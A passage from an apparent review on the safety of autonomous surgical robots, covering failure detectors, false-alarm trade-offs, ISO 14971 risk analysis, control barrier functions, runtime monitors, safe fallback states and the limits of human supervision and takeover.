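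*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that researchers can calibrate the rate of missed failures only if they have examples of unsafe behaviour. For a surgical robot, they would have to collect recordings of serious errors or stage such errors on animals or dead tissue.

With a small calibration set, the method cannot guarantee a low false-alarm rate. The lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of successful runs in the set, so guaranteeing 1 percent takes 99 runs. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, so the threshold from any one set may give a higher rate. With 19 independent runs, there is about a 14 percent chance (0.9^19 ≈ 0.135) that the threshold will produce false alarms in more than 10 percent of successful runs.

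The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new run could swap places with any calibration run without changing the probabilities. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes the slightly stronger assumption that all successful runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Distribution shift violates both assumptions. An inflamed gallbladder or a different endoscope could raise the scores throughout an operation that was going well, and the robot might then stop in far more than 5 percent of such cases. To recalibrate, a hospital would need successful runs under its own conditions, which the robot would have to perform before anyone knew the right threshold.

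Conformal prediction can also produce a range instead of an alarm. Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, used it to predict the direction and distance an instrument would move next in endoscopic surgery. They believe this was the method's first use in surgical guidance. A robotic assistant could stay farther from the instrument when the range is wide, though the guarantee would depend on the same assumption.

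### Recognising the phase at another hospital

A check before clipping only works if the system can detect that clipping is about to begin. Software can estimate the phase of an operation from video, but it is often less accurate when used at another hospital.

Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-hospital transferability of AI*, trained networks on videos of gallbladder removal, using 104 public videos from three centres and 21 that they had recorded themselves. A network trained only on their own videos was about 79.7 percent accurate on operations from that hospital. Training only on the public videos gave significantly worse results, despite there being about five times as many. Training on both sets gave the best results.

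This is encouraging for a hospital willing to record and label some of its own operations. But with an accuracy of around 80 percent, the software was wrong about a fifth of the time, which is too often for it to be a robot's only way of detecting when a safety check is due.

*Surgical Phase Recognition*, an earlier comparison of public and real-world gallbladder videos, suggests one cause. Real operations can be longer than those in curated public data and include phases missing from it. A network that has to choose from a fixed list will label an unlisted phase as a listed one. In *Challenges in multi-centric generalization*, Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) found that surgical technique and the networks' accuracy also varied between two hospitals performing gastric bypass. Yee and colleagues compare their phase network's failure in live rabbits to this problem between hospitals.

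### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a robot is assigned 1,000 cases, 20 of which it cannot handle. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent stops the robot in 18 of those 20 cases and misses two. If the detector's specificity is 95 percent, it lets the robot continue in 931 of the 980 suitable cases and stops it unnecessarily in the other 49.

The detector cuts the share of unsuitable patients among those the robot treats from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, or two of 933. Staff might still reasonably regard it as unreliable, because only 18 of its 67 alarms (27 percent) are correct.

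The table applies the error rates from the two robot experiments to the same 1,000 patients. This is only an illustration, since those experiments used small samples and tested for failed movements, not unsuitable patients.

| Detector | Unsuitable cases caught, of 20 | Suitable cases stopped, of 980 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Thompson and colleagues, position threshold | 18 | 206 | 8% |
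| Huang and colleagues, instrument camera | 19 | 24–25 | 44% |

In Thompson and colleagues' trials, 19 of the 23 alarms (83 percent) were correct. The figure falls to 8 percent here because only 2 percent of these patients are unsuitable, whereas the robot would have failed in over half of the trials. Testing on many difficult cases is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, but it makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in a hospital.

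The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they cause. If the robot stops before it has touched anything, the surgeon operates as usual and the patient loses some time. Thompson and colleagues also count harm elsewhere, such as when a supervisor is called away from another patient who needed help. Their rule is to minimise the total of missed failures and failures caused by false alarms, with the latter estimated as the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that each one causes a failure.

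For example, suppose a more cautious threshold raised sensitivity to 95 percent and lowered specificity to 90 percent. The detector would miss one unsuitable case instead of two, but stop 98 suitable cases instead of 49. Under this rule, the change is worthwhile if fewer than one in 49 false alarms causes a failure. That seems likely when each robot has its own surgeon, and less so when one surgeon supervises several. The rule also treats all failures as equally bad. If a missed case would lead to a severed bile duct and a false alarm to a short delay, an even more cautious threshold makes sense.

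A detector's specificity has to hold over the whole operation, not just at each check. If a detector had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm before each of SRT-H's 17 tasks, and the false alarms were independent, it would stop the robot in 58 percent of the operations it could handle (1 − 0.95^17). Huang and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on the highest score in each run.

### End-to-end, modular or hierarchical?

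Researchers disagree about whether a robot should have intermediate stages that a person can inspect. The choice affects whether anyone can find a misjudgement before the robot acts on it.

Supporters of end-to-end networks argue that hand-built stages limit what a robot can do. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) criticises traditional systems for being designed around one task and failing to generalise. Its policy maps images to movements without a multi-stage pipeline or cameras on the instruments, and it matched or outperformed other approaches on a range of surgical tasks. A stage can also pass its errors to the next, as the phase network did in Yee and colleagues' simulator.

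The case for modular systems is that engineers can see which stage failed. In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot they built to hold the camera during keyhole surgery. They first analysed surgical videos to find a small set of recurring camera-handling strategies. During an operation, a vision-language model selects a strategy and a direction of movement. A conventional controller then sets how far the camera moves, within fixed safety limits. Zhou and colleagues argue that systems which turn images directly into motion can locate an instrument without identifying what the surgeon is doing with it.

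The camera robot in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* has explicit, inspectable stages for interpreting the scene and choosing an action. On phantoms and pig tissue, it kept the view better centred than junior surgeons did, with 35 percent less error, and reduced shaking by 62 percent. Reported workload was also lower than with human assistance. These are good results for a modular system, but comparisons with people can't show that these stages caused them.

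STAR is a clearer example of what inspection can achieve. According to Khanna and colleagues, the surgeon can both choose and modify the robot's suturing plan. The surgeon can therefore spot a badly placed stitch on the screen and correct it there without harming the patient.

In hierarchical systems such as SRT-H, one learned network passes written instructions to another. A surgeon can read such an instruction far more easily than a stream of coordinates, and can replace it with a better one. *SRT-H* argues that neither logic-based systems nor conventional end-to-end learning copes well with long procedures on variable tissue, and reports that the robot recovered from mistakes better with the hierarchy than without it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found that hierarchical policies can outperform single-level ones on long tasks.

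But SRT-H's instructions refer to the "left tube", which specifies a position but not an anatomical structure. If the common bile duct were on the left, the instruction could accurately describe the robot's next action even though the robot was about to clip the wrong duct. An instruction that named the duct and gave the evidence for identifying it would be more useful to a supervisor, but the network would need training data with those labels.

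A modular or hierarchical design seems better for irreversible steps, because a surgeon or a separate program can reject the decision before the robot moves. An end-to-end network could also learn when to stop, but testers would have to infer this from its behaviour in many difficult cases. None of these studies made the comparison that would settle the question, which is to test all three designs on the same organs, including some that none of them should clip, and count correct refusals as well as completed operations.

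## What stops a wrong decision from injuring the patient?

A policy can be wrong without showing uncertainty, so a medical robot also needs safeguards that work when a mistake goes undetected. Engineers can limit how hard the instruments push and how fast and where they move, stop an energy tool from firing, and run a separate program that halts the robot when it breaks a rule. These safeguards work well against dangerous movements but do much less against a smooth, gentle movement aimed at the wrong structure.

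### Tracing a hazard from cause to harm

Manufacturers usually choose safeguards by following ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard (ISO, 2019). The table applies these terms to a clip placed on the wrong duct during gallbladder removal.

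| Term | In this example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A clip applier that can crush or close a duct |
| Sequence of events | Inflammation hides the anatomy, the policy mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, and the robot moves the applier to it |
| Hazardous situation | The common bile duct lies between the applier's jaws |
| Harm | The clip blocks the flow of bile, and if the robot goes on to cut, the patient may need major reconstructive surgery |

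The manufacturer then estimates how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. In the guide *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, the head of the group responsible for the standard, writes that this probability can be calculated as P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm.

Suppose the robot approaches the common duct in one operation in 250, and half of these cases end in lasting injury (P2 = 0.5). The overall risk of injury is then 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one patient in 500. If the robot had to pause after clipping so that a surgeon could check the anatomy before the cut, P2 might fall to 0.1 and the risk to one in 2,500. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate for a new robot. The manufacturer should also assess a clipped duct and a severed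 duct as separate risks, because they differ in severity.

Many manufacturers plot severity against probability on a chart, with zones for negligible risks, risks that need more work and unacceptable ones. The standard requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the criteria. Two companies could both follow it and still disagree about whether a risk of one in 2,500 is acceptable.

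If a risk is too high, van Vroonhoven gives an order of preference for reducing it:

1. Change the design so that the hazardous situation can't occur. For example, the surgeon could place all the clips and leave the robot to hold the gallbladder.
2. Add protective measures, such as barriers, alarms or an automatic stop.
3. Give users warnings, instructions and training, such as advice not to use the robot on a badly inflamed gallbladder.

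The manufacturer has to verify that each measure works and hasn't created a new risk. Developers of autonomous robots will often find the safest option unattractive because it removes the task they set out to automate.

Published analyses of medical robots have focused on the machinery. *Safety Issues in the Development of an Innovative Medical Parallel Robot*, about a robot for kidney surgery, sorts hazards into mechanical, electrical, thermal, vibration, noise and ergonomic categories, and lists a collision between the robot's platform and the patient. *Risk Assessment-Oriented Design of a Needle Insertion Robotic System*, about a robot for treating liver tumours, uses similar categories and includes the risk that a bent needle could pierce the hepatic artery or the portal vein. None of these covers a robot choosing the wrong target, so the analysis of an autonomous robot needs another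 category.

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) explains that the guidance adds considerations to the existing process without adding requirements. The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. It is debatable whether it covers surgical policies that use generative methods, such as the diffusion network that operated on live rabbits.

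### Limits on force, speed and position

The simplest protective measures limit what the motors can do, whatever the policy commands. A force limit stops an instrument from pressing harder once a sensor reads a set value. A speed limit reduces how far the tool travels before it can be stopped. A tool moving at 50 millimetres per second travels 5 millimetres in a tenth of a second, compared with 1 millimetre at 10 millimetres per second.

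A workspace limit keeps the tool inside a chosen region. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), the region is an ellipsoid, and the limit applies once the robot starts a stitch so that it can't pull the needle far enough to tear the tissue. The limit backs up a separate check for unfamiliar situations. *SSP* also keeps the robot close to positions that appeared in its training demonstrations, because its model of how the robot moves is unreliable elsewhere.

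In keyhole surgery, a shaft that strays from its pivot point at the incision can injure the abdominal wall. Some robots have a linkage that holds this point in place mechanically. Others calculate it in software, which is more flexible but works only if the robot has located the incision correctly.

Marinho, Adorno and colleagues applied the same idea to surgery through the nose in *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (2018). Their software kept two instrument shafts close to set points at the nostrils and deeper in a 3D-printed head. With 12 such constraints active, the team sent both tools along paths that would have made them collide, and the tools moved around each other.

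Limits on force, speed and workspace would not prevent a robot from clipping the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct. Closing the clip takes no unusual force or speed, and the two ducts are so close together that any useful workspace would include both.

### Keeping a tool away from a vessel

A surgeon or a program can also mark a forbidden region around a vessel. Some early systems applied the constraint only when the tool reached the boundary, which could make the robot jerk. Another approach slowed the tool in every direction as it came closer, which hindered even harmless movements alongside the vessel.

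A control barrier function avoids both problems by limiting only the speed of approach and lowering that limit gradually. If h is the distance from the tool to the boundary, the condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the tool approaches. The constant γ sets how fast the tool may approach at a given distance. With γ at 2 per second and 5 millimetres of clearance, the limit is 10 millimetres per second. At 2 millimetres it is 4 millimetres per second, and at the boundary it is zero. A tool that started 5 millimetres away and always approached at the limit would be 1.8 millimetres away after half a second and 0.7 millimetres away after a second (h = 5e^(−2t)), and in theory would never cross the boundary.

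Engineers build this condition into a safety filter, a program between the policy and the motors. The filter changes the proposed command as little as necessary to satisfy the condition, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes. Suppose that, 5 millimetres from the vessel, the policy commands 15 millimetres per second towards it and 8 along it. The filter reduces the 15 to 10 and leaves the 8 unchanged. It doesn't depend on how the policy computed the command, so it can be used with a neural network that nobody can inspect.

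Marinho and colleagues tested an equivalent rule on a real robot arm. They commanded the tool to move 45 millimetres downwards, through an imaginary plane 25 millimetres below its starting point. The tool crossed the plane without the rule, but stayed above it with the rule at all five values of the constant, from 0 to 16. At 0, the tool couldn't move towards the plane at all.

### Sensor error, delay and moving tissue

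The calculation above assumes that the robot has the exact positions of the tool and the vessel. If the measured distance can be wrong by 1 millimetre, the true distance may be 4 millimetres when the reading is 5, and the safe limit falls from 10 to 8 millimetres per second. If the reading is also a tenth of a second old, a tool approaching at 8 millimetres per second has moved 0.8 millimetres closer. That leaves 3.2 millimetres of clearance and a limit of 6.4 millimetres per second.

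A robot that ignored the measurement error could be a millimetre inside the forbidden region when its measured distance from the region reached zero. Engineers can widen the region to allow for this, but the extra margin takes up space that the surgeon may need. The cystic duct joins the common bile duct, so a wide region around one would cover part of the other.

Delay is more dangerous when γ is large. If γ is 20 per second, 5 millimetres of clearance would permit an approach at 100 millimetres per second. The tool would travel 10 millimetres in a tenth of a second, crossing the boundary before the robot registered any change. For a tool that starts at rest and approaches as fast as the rule allows, γ multiplied by the delay must be no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, to avoid crossing the boundary. With a delay of a tenth of a second, γ can therefore be at most about 3.7 per second. In simulations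 for *SSP*, raising γ from 5 to 25 roughly halved the average safety margin.

Living tissue moves too. If breathing carries the vessel towards the tool at 4 millimetres per second, the tool can approach at no more than 6 millimetres per second when the clearance is 5 millimetres. At 1 millimetre of clearance, it has to retreat at 2 millimetres per second. Marinho and colleagues simulated a similar problem with two robotic tools. The tools collided when the first ignored the second and the second treated the first as stationary. Accounting for the first tool's motion prevented the collision.

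*SSP* allows for some of these errors by subtracting the largest ones measured in earlier runs from the safety margin. This gives a mathematical guarantee only if later errors are no larger, which is a strong assumption for tissue the robot hasn't encountered before.

In *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot that cuts around early tumours in the digestive tract. They used barriers to keep it from cutting into the tumour being removed or another nearby. If something disturbs the robot, the tool may cross the intended boundary, but the framework still guarantees a limit on how far, which depends on the disturbance.

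### How well do barriers work in tests?

*SSP* tested the same filter with several policies in a surgical simulator. The table shows results with a cylindrical forbidden region. Each figure is based on 60 runs. A run counts as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without entering the region.

| Task and type of policy | Entered region, no filter | Entered region, with filter | Safe completions, no filter | Safe completions, with filter |
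|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a needle, reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up a needle, imitation learning | 100% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Retrieve gauze, reinforcement learning | 72% | 0% | 12% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze, imitation learning | 75% | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Move a block between pegs, imitation learning | 100% | 10% | 0% | 65% |

The filter greatly reduced violations in every row, and the reinforcement-learning policies usually still completed the task. The imitation-learning policy for picking up a needle stayed out of the region but failed the task in 83 percent of runs. It may have kept trying a route to the needle that the filter blocked. The 18 percent violation rate in the gauze task is high for a method with a formal guarantee, and the guarantee's assumptions presumably didn't hold in those runs.

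On a research version of the da Vinci, the unfiltered policy entered the forbidden region in all ten trials, and the filtered policy entered it in none. This is a large improvement, but zero violations in ten trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

The team also had the robot cut along a planned path on a model lung, past a region that stood for an important vessel. With the filter on, the robot detoured around the region and then rejoined the path. The detour protects the vessel, but in a cancer operation it could leave part of the tumour behind. A manufacturer following ISO 14971 would have to assess that as a new risk.

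Such tests are rare. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found that fewer than 3 percent of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed to match regulations.

### Interlocks, redundant sensors and monitors

An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. In the rabbit experiments, the energy tool could fire only if five conditions held. Two of them depended on the policy's own output, and a condition like that adds little protection. To prevent a wrong clip, an interlock would need evidence that doesn't come from the policy, such as an X-ray of the ducts or a surgeon's confirmation.

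Redundant sensors protect against faulty measurements. If each of two position sensors fails unnoticed in one operation in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one operation in a million. A disagreement between two sensors is a reason to stop, and a third can help identify the faulty one. But independence is hard to achieve inside the body. Blood on the endoscope's lens affects every program that uses its images, and two cameras with clean lenses can show the same misleading anatomy.

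A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the robot during the procedure and limits or stops it when a rule is broken. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) describes an early one with rules for each part of a task, so that it could warn the surgeon before an error caused harm. Its developers tested it on only one task, removing damaged tissue, in a few laboratory trials by non-experts without real tissue.

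*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes a monitor that first identifies the current gesture, then uses a classifier trained to recognise errors in that gesture. Identifying the gesture is necessary because opening the gripper is correct when putting a block down but an error when carrying it. The developers also built a simulator in which they could introduce software faults without damaging a real robot.

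The monitor's F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.76 would mean the monitor missed about a quarter of the errors and about a quarter of its alarms were false. The average reaction window was 1,693 milliseconds for moving blocks but only 57 for suturing. A person can't respond in 57 milliseconds, so a suturing monitor would have to stop or restrict the robot by itself.

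A monitor also needs to be independent of the policy it monitors. If both get the phase of the operation from the same network, one misidentified phase can cause errors in both. Separate sensors, a separate processor, and simple rules that engineers can test thoroughly all help.

### When stopping is dangerous

Once a monitor detects a problem, the robot has to enter a safe state, a condition in which the fault won't harm the patient. Freezing in place is usually right for a tool in free space, but it can be a bad choice when the tool is attached to the patient. The table gives examples of possible fallbacks, which surgeons would have to check for each procedure.

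| What the robot is doing | Danger if it freezes | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a needle that is halfway through tissue | Breathing pulls the tissue against the needle and may tear it | Let the arm yield to small forces until a surgeon can release the needle or finish the stitch |
| Closing a clip on an artery | The half-closed clip may slip off or damage the wall | Finish closing if the artery has been confirmed as the right one, otherwise open the clip and back away |
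| Cutting with electric current | The tool keeps heating the tissue if the current stays on | Switch off the current before doing anything else |
| Pressing on a bleeding vessel | Little at first, but withdrawing would restart the bleeding | Keep pressing gently until a surgeon takes over |
| Working near a vessel that has started to bleed | Blood loss continues and the idle arm may block access | Move clear by a known safe route and call the surgeon |

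No single command is right in all these cases. The robot has to track what its instruments are doing and carry out the right fallback with whatever still works after the fault. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what each part does when it loses power, such as whether the arm locks and whether the gripper stays closed.

A safety filter can also leave the robot stuck, as it apparently did in many of the needle runs. Its constraints can conflict too. If a vessel moves towards the tool from one side, and the only way to retreat would push the shaft against the incision, there may be no command that satisfies both limits. Someone has to decide beforehand which limit to relax. Bending the skin slightly at the incision is probably better than piercing an artery, but this is a medical judgement that the filter's mathematics can't provide.

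### Structures the robot has not located

All these geometric rules depend on a correct map of the patient. *SSP* has people set the forbidden regions by hand and leaves detecting them from camera images to future work. Kim and colleagues assume the system has already located the tumours. Marinho and colleagues call calibration a major concern because some inaccuracy remained visible even with a rigid plastic head.

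Engineers can allow for an error of a few millimetres if they know how large it can be. A wrong label is much worse. Suppose the robot mistakes the cystic duct for the common duct and puts the forbidden region around it. The filter would then keep the clip applier away from the cystic duct, which it should clip, and let it approach the common duct, which it must not touch. This could happen even with perfect distance measurements and the barrier condition satisfied throughout. A vessel missing from the map would have no protection, much as ROBODOC's plan did not protect the muscles around the hip.

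In the earlier example, the robot mistakenly approached the common bile duct in one operation in 250. A perfect barrier around the wrong duct would not reduce that rate. If a separate check of the anatomy before clipping caught nine in ten of these mistakes, the rate would fall to one in 2,500.

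## Can a supervising clinician step in before harm is done?

A supervising clinician can often prevent harm if the robot pauses before an irreversible step and leaves time to check it. Stopping a mistake already under way is much harder, because a tool close to a vessel can reach it before a person reacts. Automatic limits can make up for slow reactions, but they rely on a correct map of the anatomy, so a person still has to catch the error if the robot chooses the wrong duct.

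### Forms of oversight

Supervision can mean several different arrangements, and each catches different errors.

| Form of oversight | Example | What the clinician can catch | What the clinician can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Bone milling | A wrong target or path that is visible in the plan | Later changes, and anything the plan leaves out |
| Confirming each step | STAR's operator approving each firing of the needle | A wrong target, just before the robot acts on it | A slip during the step |
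| Watching with a stop control | AquaBeam and its foot pedal | A visible error that develops slowly | A fast error, or one that looks normal |
| Responding to alarms | Aletta | Problems the robot detects | Problems the robot doesn't detect |
| Supervising several robots remotely | None established in clinical use | One problem at a time | Simultaneous problems, and anything off camera |

Approving a plan doesn't protect against a registration error, in which the robot follows a good plan in the wrong place. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, note that current robots typically don't check the registration independently. In the team's earlier work on spine surgery, people judged from images how well an X-ray matched a three-dimensional scan. They could tell large errors from small ones better than chance,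 but not reliably enough for surgery. The review also describes an automated check, which failed in over 6 percent of cases.

Having the surgeon confirm each step is the best protection against clipping the wrong duct, because the tool stays still while the surgeon looks. But the surgeon has to look properly each time, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that surgeons who repeatedly accept a system's recommendations can slip from active reasoning into passive confirmation.

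Some robots combine several safeguards. In *Preliminary clinical experience of robot-assisted surgery in treatment with genioplasty*, a report on reshaping the chin, the surgeon confirmed the drill's position before the robot drilled. The arm stopped and withdrew automatically if a reading exceeded its threshold. The surgeon also had a foot switch and an emergency stop.

A clinician who relies on a stop control has to watch the whole time and, as Thompson and colleagues point out, predict what the robot will do next. A robot that signals when it needs help removes this burden, but then the patient's safety depends on the robot detecting its own problems.

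Supervising several robots adds the risk that two of them will need help at once. Suppose each robot needs its supervisor 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With three robots, when one needs help, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of the other two does too (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10). With ten robots, the chance is 37 percent. Waiting a minute for the supervisor is far more dangerous for a patient with a bleeding artery than for one having blood drawn.

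*On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that more autonomy doesn't have to mean less human oversight, because staff still prepare and position the patient and choose the robot's task and path. That is true, but staff do most of this work before the robot moves, so it can't stop a mistake during the procedure.

### How far does the tool travel before a person stops it?

An intervention has four steps. If a clip applier drifts towards an artery, for example, the supervisor has to notice the movement, recognise that it isn't planned, decide whether to stop the robot or correct it, and press the control.

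Suppose all this takes 1.5 seconds. A tool moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 15 millimetres in that time. If the artery is 5 millimetres away, the tool reaches it after half a second, one second before the supervisor stops the robot. Watching alone would protect the artery only if the tool moved slower than 3.3 millimetres per second, or even slower if the arm needed time to brake.

People can react faster than that when they know exactly what to wait for. In *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*, Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014) tested 47 medical students and eye surgeons. Each looked through a surgical microscope, held down a switch and released it when a green light came on. They took an average of 0.32 seconds to react by hand and 0.33 by foot. An ordinary surgical foot pedal took another 0.06 seconds to spring back, compared with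 0.01 for a small joystick.

These times are close to best-case because participants had nothing to interpret and only one possible response. The team also discarded reactions slower than half a second, so the averages leave out lapses of attention, which matter most for safety.

Studies of bone drilling measure a more realistic response. In *Validation of a surgical drill with a haptic interface in spine surgery*, three spine surgeons drilled through the lamina, the thin bone at the back of the spinal canal, and stopped when they noticed the drill break through. They took 0.23 seconds on average and 0.76 at the slowest. The drill travelled 3.5 millimetres past the bone on average and 7.1 at worst. With automatic detection, the average distance was 2.9 millimetres shorter.

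Other drilling studies found larger differences. In *Force-sensing drill-through detection and automatic stopping in a porcine distal humerus model*, a robot drilling pig bone overshot by 0.9 millimetres on average, compared with 6.6 for drilling by hand. *Cobotic drilling assistant for orthopedic surgery using Gaussian process-based breakthrough detection* cites tests in which experienced surgeons overshot normal bone by 5.1 millimetres with a sharp bit and 21.1 with a blunt one. The surgeons in all these tests held the drill and could feel the resistance disappear, which a supervisor watching a robot on a screen would not be able to do.

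### Taking over from a machine

No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly surgeons take over when an autonomous surgical robot fails unexpectedly. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover, but finds that researchers in this field rarely test handovers.

The closest evidence comes from driving. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average of 2.72 seconds for drivers to respond to a request to take over. A surgical tool moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel 27 millimetres in that time. In the study's own road tests, the two cars gave about half a second's warning before they left the lane. A driver warned that late learns what is going wrong but has no time to prevent it, and a clinician supervising a surgical robot could be in the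 same position.

An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest people take. *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020), which used a da Vinci console as the controls of a driving simulator, cites takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent conditions. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to plan for the whole range of times. Drivers are an imperfect stand-in for surgeons. Surgeons would presumably be watching more closely, but an instrument approaching the wrong duct is harder to recognise than a car leaving its lane.

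Experienced operators may wait longer than novices before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot finding its way around obstacles. Novices acted on obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while operators who knew the robot better gave it more time to solve the problem itself. Waiting makes sense when a robot is stuck in a corner, but it could injure the patient when a robot is pulling on an artery.

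### Why reliable robots are hard to supervise

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves its operators two general tasks, monitoring the system and taking over from it. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* cites later findings that when people move from operating a system to supervising it, their attention drops, they lose track of the situation, and they become worse at detecting errors and taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

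This is partly because people can't concentrate for hours on a screen where almost nothing goes wrong. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that operators of very reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. In the earlier invented example, the robot approached the common bile duct by mistake in one operation in 250. A surgeon who supervised 100 operations a year would see this about once every two and a half years, and would have to be paying attention at that moment to step in.

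Researchers call this lack of vigilance automation complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the system gave no alert. For example, a surgeon might notice that a duct looks too wide to be the cystic duct, but let the robot clip it because the software has labelled it "cystic duct, 97.25 percent". *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that such precise figures can make a result look more certain than the data justify.

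In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. *The digital scalpel*, an article on AI in surgery, draws on this research to argue that the main danger is too much trust in AI rather than too little.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. As machines did more of the work, operators' workload fell and routine performance improved, but operators understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to resume manual control. Researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If it applies to surgery, clinicians may be least prepared to take over from the robots that least often need intervention.

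### Does supervising a robot erode a surgeon's skill?

A surgeon who takes over also has to be able to finish the operation by hand. The best-known evidence that AI might weaken doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 1,443 procedures they did without AI, some in the three months before the software was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The share of procedures in which they found at least one precancerous growth (adenoma) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

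This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients differed before and after, and Zhou thinks some differences probably remained even though the analysis adjusted for several. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the scope, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation and finds no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

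A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
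|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. It also counted polyps of a certain size, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. Together, these results make a large loss of skill in colonoscopy seem unlikely, but they don't settle whether a small one occurs.

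This evidence is only indirect for surgical robots, because a doctor using polyp software still practices the manual skills of steering the scope and examining the bowel, while a surgeon who only watches a robot gets no such practice. Yang, Kang and colleagues cite evidence that results in one type of catheter repair of the heart's mitral valve are still improving after 200 cases. A doctor who does 40 of these repairs a year reaches 200 in five years. If a robot did three quarters of them, the same doctor would need 20 years, and the remaining cases would probably be the hardest.

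Hospitals could maintain surgeons' manual skills by reserving some cases for manual surgery or using simulators. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well when AI guidance is switched off.

### Showing what the robot is about to do

Displaying the robot's intended movement gives the supervisor more time to respond. SRT-H, for example, generates about two seconds of movement at a time. If a screen showed that path before the robot followed it, a supervisor who needed 1.5 seconds to respond could prevent a collision at the end of the path, but not one near the start.

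In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people used a joystick to help a robot with shelving and sorting tasks. In each task, 88 percent preferred an interface with visual or auditory feedback to one without. This preference does not show that feedback helps people catch more errors.

Cho and colleagues describe a test closer to surgery, in which a person and a robot shared control while drilling holes for spinal screws. The system combined an augmented-reality display, touch feedback and a model of where the surgeon was looking. It outperformed either the surgeon or the robot alone. The test compared complete systems, so the improvement may not be due to the display.

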